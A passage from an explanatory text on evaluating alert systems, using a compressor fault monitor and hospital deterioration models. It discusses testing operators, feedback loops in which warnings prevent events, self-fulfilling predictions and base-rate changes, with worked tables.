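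The experiment is still a useful model for testing alerts because it measured the state of the plant as well as the operator's speed. A participant's first reaction time did not help to predict success in either statistical model, so a test that only timed reactions would not have shown whether participants succeeded. The number of alarms strongly predicted failure, but this is partly circular, since mishandling a fault sets off more alarms.

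All three scenarios involved a real fault, so the experiment could not show how often people act when they shouldn't. A test of the compressor's messages should include false alerts in realistic proportions, and measure:

- how often operators take the action that the message justifies, and how often they take one that it doesn't;
- the time from the alert to the first correct action;
- how well they run the rest of the plant in the meantime;
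- whether, with the screen hidden, they can say how likely the fault is and how long they have.

The tester should judge a decision by what the operator knew at the time rather than by the outcome. Shutting down after a warning of a 5% chance of compressor failure is correct even if the bearing proves healthy. The tester should count needless shutdowns separately because they cost money.

The last measure can reveal a misunderstanding even when the operator acts correctly, such as when an operator shuts down promptly but wrongly believes that a fault is certain. A small test can miss such errors. If none of 20 operators misreads a message, the true rate of misreading could still be as high as 14%.

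### Tracking alerts in service

Once the system is in use, the plant should record the number of alerts per shift, the share that are true at each level, and how long before the event they come. A stricter level usually improves the second figure but catches fewer events. Joshi, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*, report these figures for a hospital in Wigan, England. Their model gives amber and red alerts for patients likely to need intensive care or die. They compared it with NEWS2, the standard British score based on vital signs, at the level that calls for an emergency response. The results for 2,625 patients were:

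| Alert | Hit rate | Positive predictive value | Share within 24 hours of the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS2 | 38% | 16% | 43% |
| Amber | 20% | 45% | 74% |
| Red | 14% | 60% | 82% |

(The last column leaves out alerts with no later event.)

Red alerts are far more likely to be correct than NEWS2 alerts, but a hospital that used only red alerts would miss most of the patients who deteriorate. Joshi and colleagues therefore propose using their model alongside NEWS2, with amber alerts calling for closer monitoring and red alerts for an emergency response.

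An alert that comes close to the event may leave staff too little time to act. In the study by Tuttle and colleagues, the median sepsis alert came two hours before sepsis began, and a quarter of the alerts came 45 minutes or less before it. Whether that is enough depends on how long treatment takes to arrange, so the designer should compare the warning time with the time staff need to respond.

The cost-loss rule can help in choosing between thresholds. In the trauma study, a strict threshold identified 31 of 67 deaths with 10 false alerts, while a low one identified 56 deaths with 128 false alerts. The low threshold therefore identified 25 more deaths but produced 118 more false alerts. It is the better choice if missing a patient who will die is more than about five times as bad as a false alert, provided that staff can help those patients and still respond to the alerts.

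False alerts can increase even when the predicted condition has not become more common and the model ranks patients about as well as before. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* describes such an increase at one hospital, for three conditions over several years. Staff were recording more observations per patient, which probably explains it. A second hospital had no such increase.

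### When a warning prevents the event

A true alert can look false in the records if the response to it prevents the predicted event. This can happen in hospitals as well as at the compressor. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors who see the prediction may prevent the drop with fluids and drugs.

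Suppose that such a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and 40 of them would develop low blood pressure without early treatment. Another 20 cases occur among the 900 patients with no alert. If treatment prevents 30 of the 40 cases, the records are misleading:

| | If nobody acted on the alerts | In the records |
|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 10% |
| Hit rate | 67% (40 of 60) | 33% (10 of 30) |
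| Negative predictive value | 98% | 98% |

A manager who saw only the last column might switch off a system that was preventing 30 cases. The negative predictive value stays the same because the alerts changed nothing for patients who didn't have one.

The plant can avoid the problem by inspecting the compressor's bearing after each shutdown, but hospitals often have no equivalent inspection. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend recording how often staff follow the advice. When few flagged patients deteriorate, the system may be working well if staff nearly always treat those patients, but the alerts are probably false if staff ignore them.

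Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a statistical correction. In terms of counts, it comes to:

true predictive value = recorded predictive value + events prevented / number of alerts

In the example, this is 10% + 30/100 = 40%. The 30 is hard to find because it depends on how well the treatment works. Estimating that requires comparing treated and untreated patients who are otherwise alike, and doctors may choose whom to treat for reasons that the records don't contain. The correction worked well in simulations, but it applies only to systems that make one prediction per patient, so it would not suit a system like P-WIN.

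A more direct method is to withhold alerts about some patients at random and see what happens to them. Ansari and colleagues warn that this becomes hard to justify once staff depend on the alerts. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomizing whole wards or hospitals before the alerts enter general use. This would also show whether the alerts help patients.

Randomized trials have not yet shown that alerts from predictive models reduce deaths. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, reviewed 28 randomized trials and estimated that these alerts multiplied the odds of death by 1.22, but the plausible range ran from 0.61 to 2.31, which includes both a large benefit and a large harm. There is better evidence that alerts can speed up treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*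 describes a trial in Thailand in which sepsis alerts raised the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60% to 68%.

The opposite error can occur when a harmful prediction makes itself come true. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that refuses ECMO, a machine that does the work of the lungs, to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. Those patients then die, and the records seem to confirm the prediction. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can do harm without becoming less accurate by the usual measures. Interpreting accuracy figures from a system in use therefore requires a record of what people did in response to its predictions.

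### When the base rate changes

Suppose that the plant switches to a better lubricant, and bearing faults fall from 1% to 0.2% of shifts. The monitor still has a 95% hit rate and a 95% correct rejection rate. Over 10,000 shifts, the results change as follows:

| | Faults in 1% of shifts | Faults in 0.2% of shifts |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 95 | 19 |
| False alerts | 495 | 499 |
| All alerts | 590 | 518 |
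| Positive predictive value | 16% | 4% |

A message that still read "16 in 100 alerts like this are real" would overstate the risk fourfold. The number of alerts hardly changes, so counting them would not reveal the problem. Tracking the share of alerts that are true could reveal it, but it might take a long time. With two shifts a day, the operators would get roughly 38 alerts a year, of which one or two would be true instead of about seven. The plant could detect the problem sooner by combining records from similar compressors.

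A change in the people or machines that a system monitors can change how many alerts it sends. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* compared alerts before and after each health system's first case of COVID-19. Three weeks after the first case, the hospitals had 35% fewer patients than three weeks before it, but 43% more alerts a day. These counts do not show how many of the extra alerts were true.

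Bayes' rule can help show whether a change in base rate fully explains a change in predictive value. When Joshi and colleagues extended their evaluation to September 2025, 2.8% of patients deteriorated, down from 3.3%. With unchanged hit and correct rejection rates, this would have lowered the predictive value of red alerts from 60% to about 56%, but it fell to 39%. Joshi and colleagues call the model's performance consistent, which is hard to reconcile with that drop. The predictive value of NEWS2 alerts also fell, from 16% to 11%, so changes in the patients or the records may be part of the cause. Staff may also have prevented some of the predicted events.

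A new base rate can also change the best alert setting. These are the costs over 10,000 shifts for the three compressor settings, if the operator shuts down after every alert:

| Alert setting | Faults in 1% of shifts | Faults in 0.2% of shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | $16.8 million | $11.4 million |
| Slightly stricter | $15.7 million | $7.9 million |
| Much stricter | $32.0 million | $6.8 million |

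The strictest setting was the most expensive when faults were common, because it missed 30 of them. With the new lubricant it misses only six and avoids hundreds of needless shutdowns, so it becomes the cheapest of the three. The plant should therefore change the alert setting first, and then recalculate the probability in the message. About 33 in 100 alerts would be real at the strictest setting.
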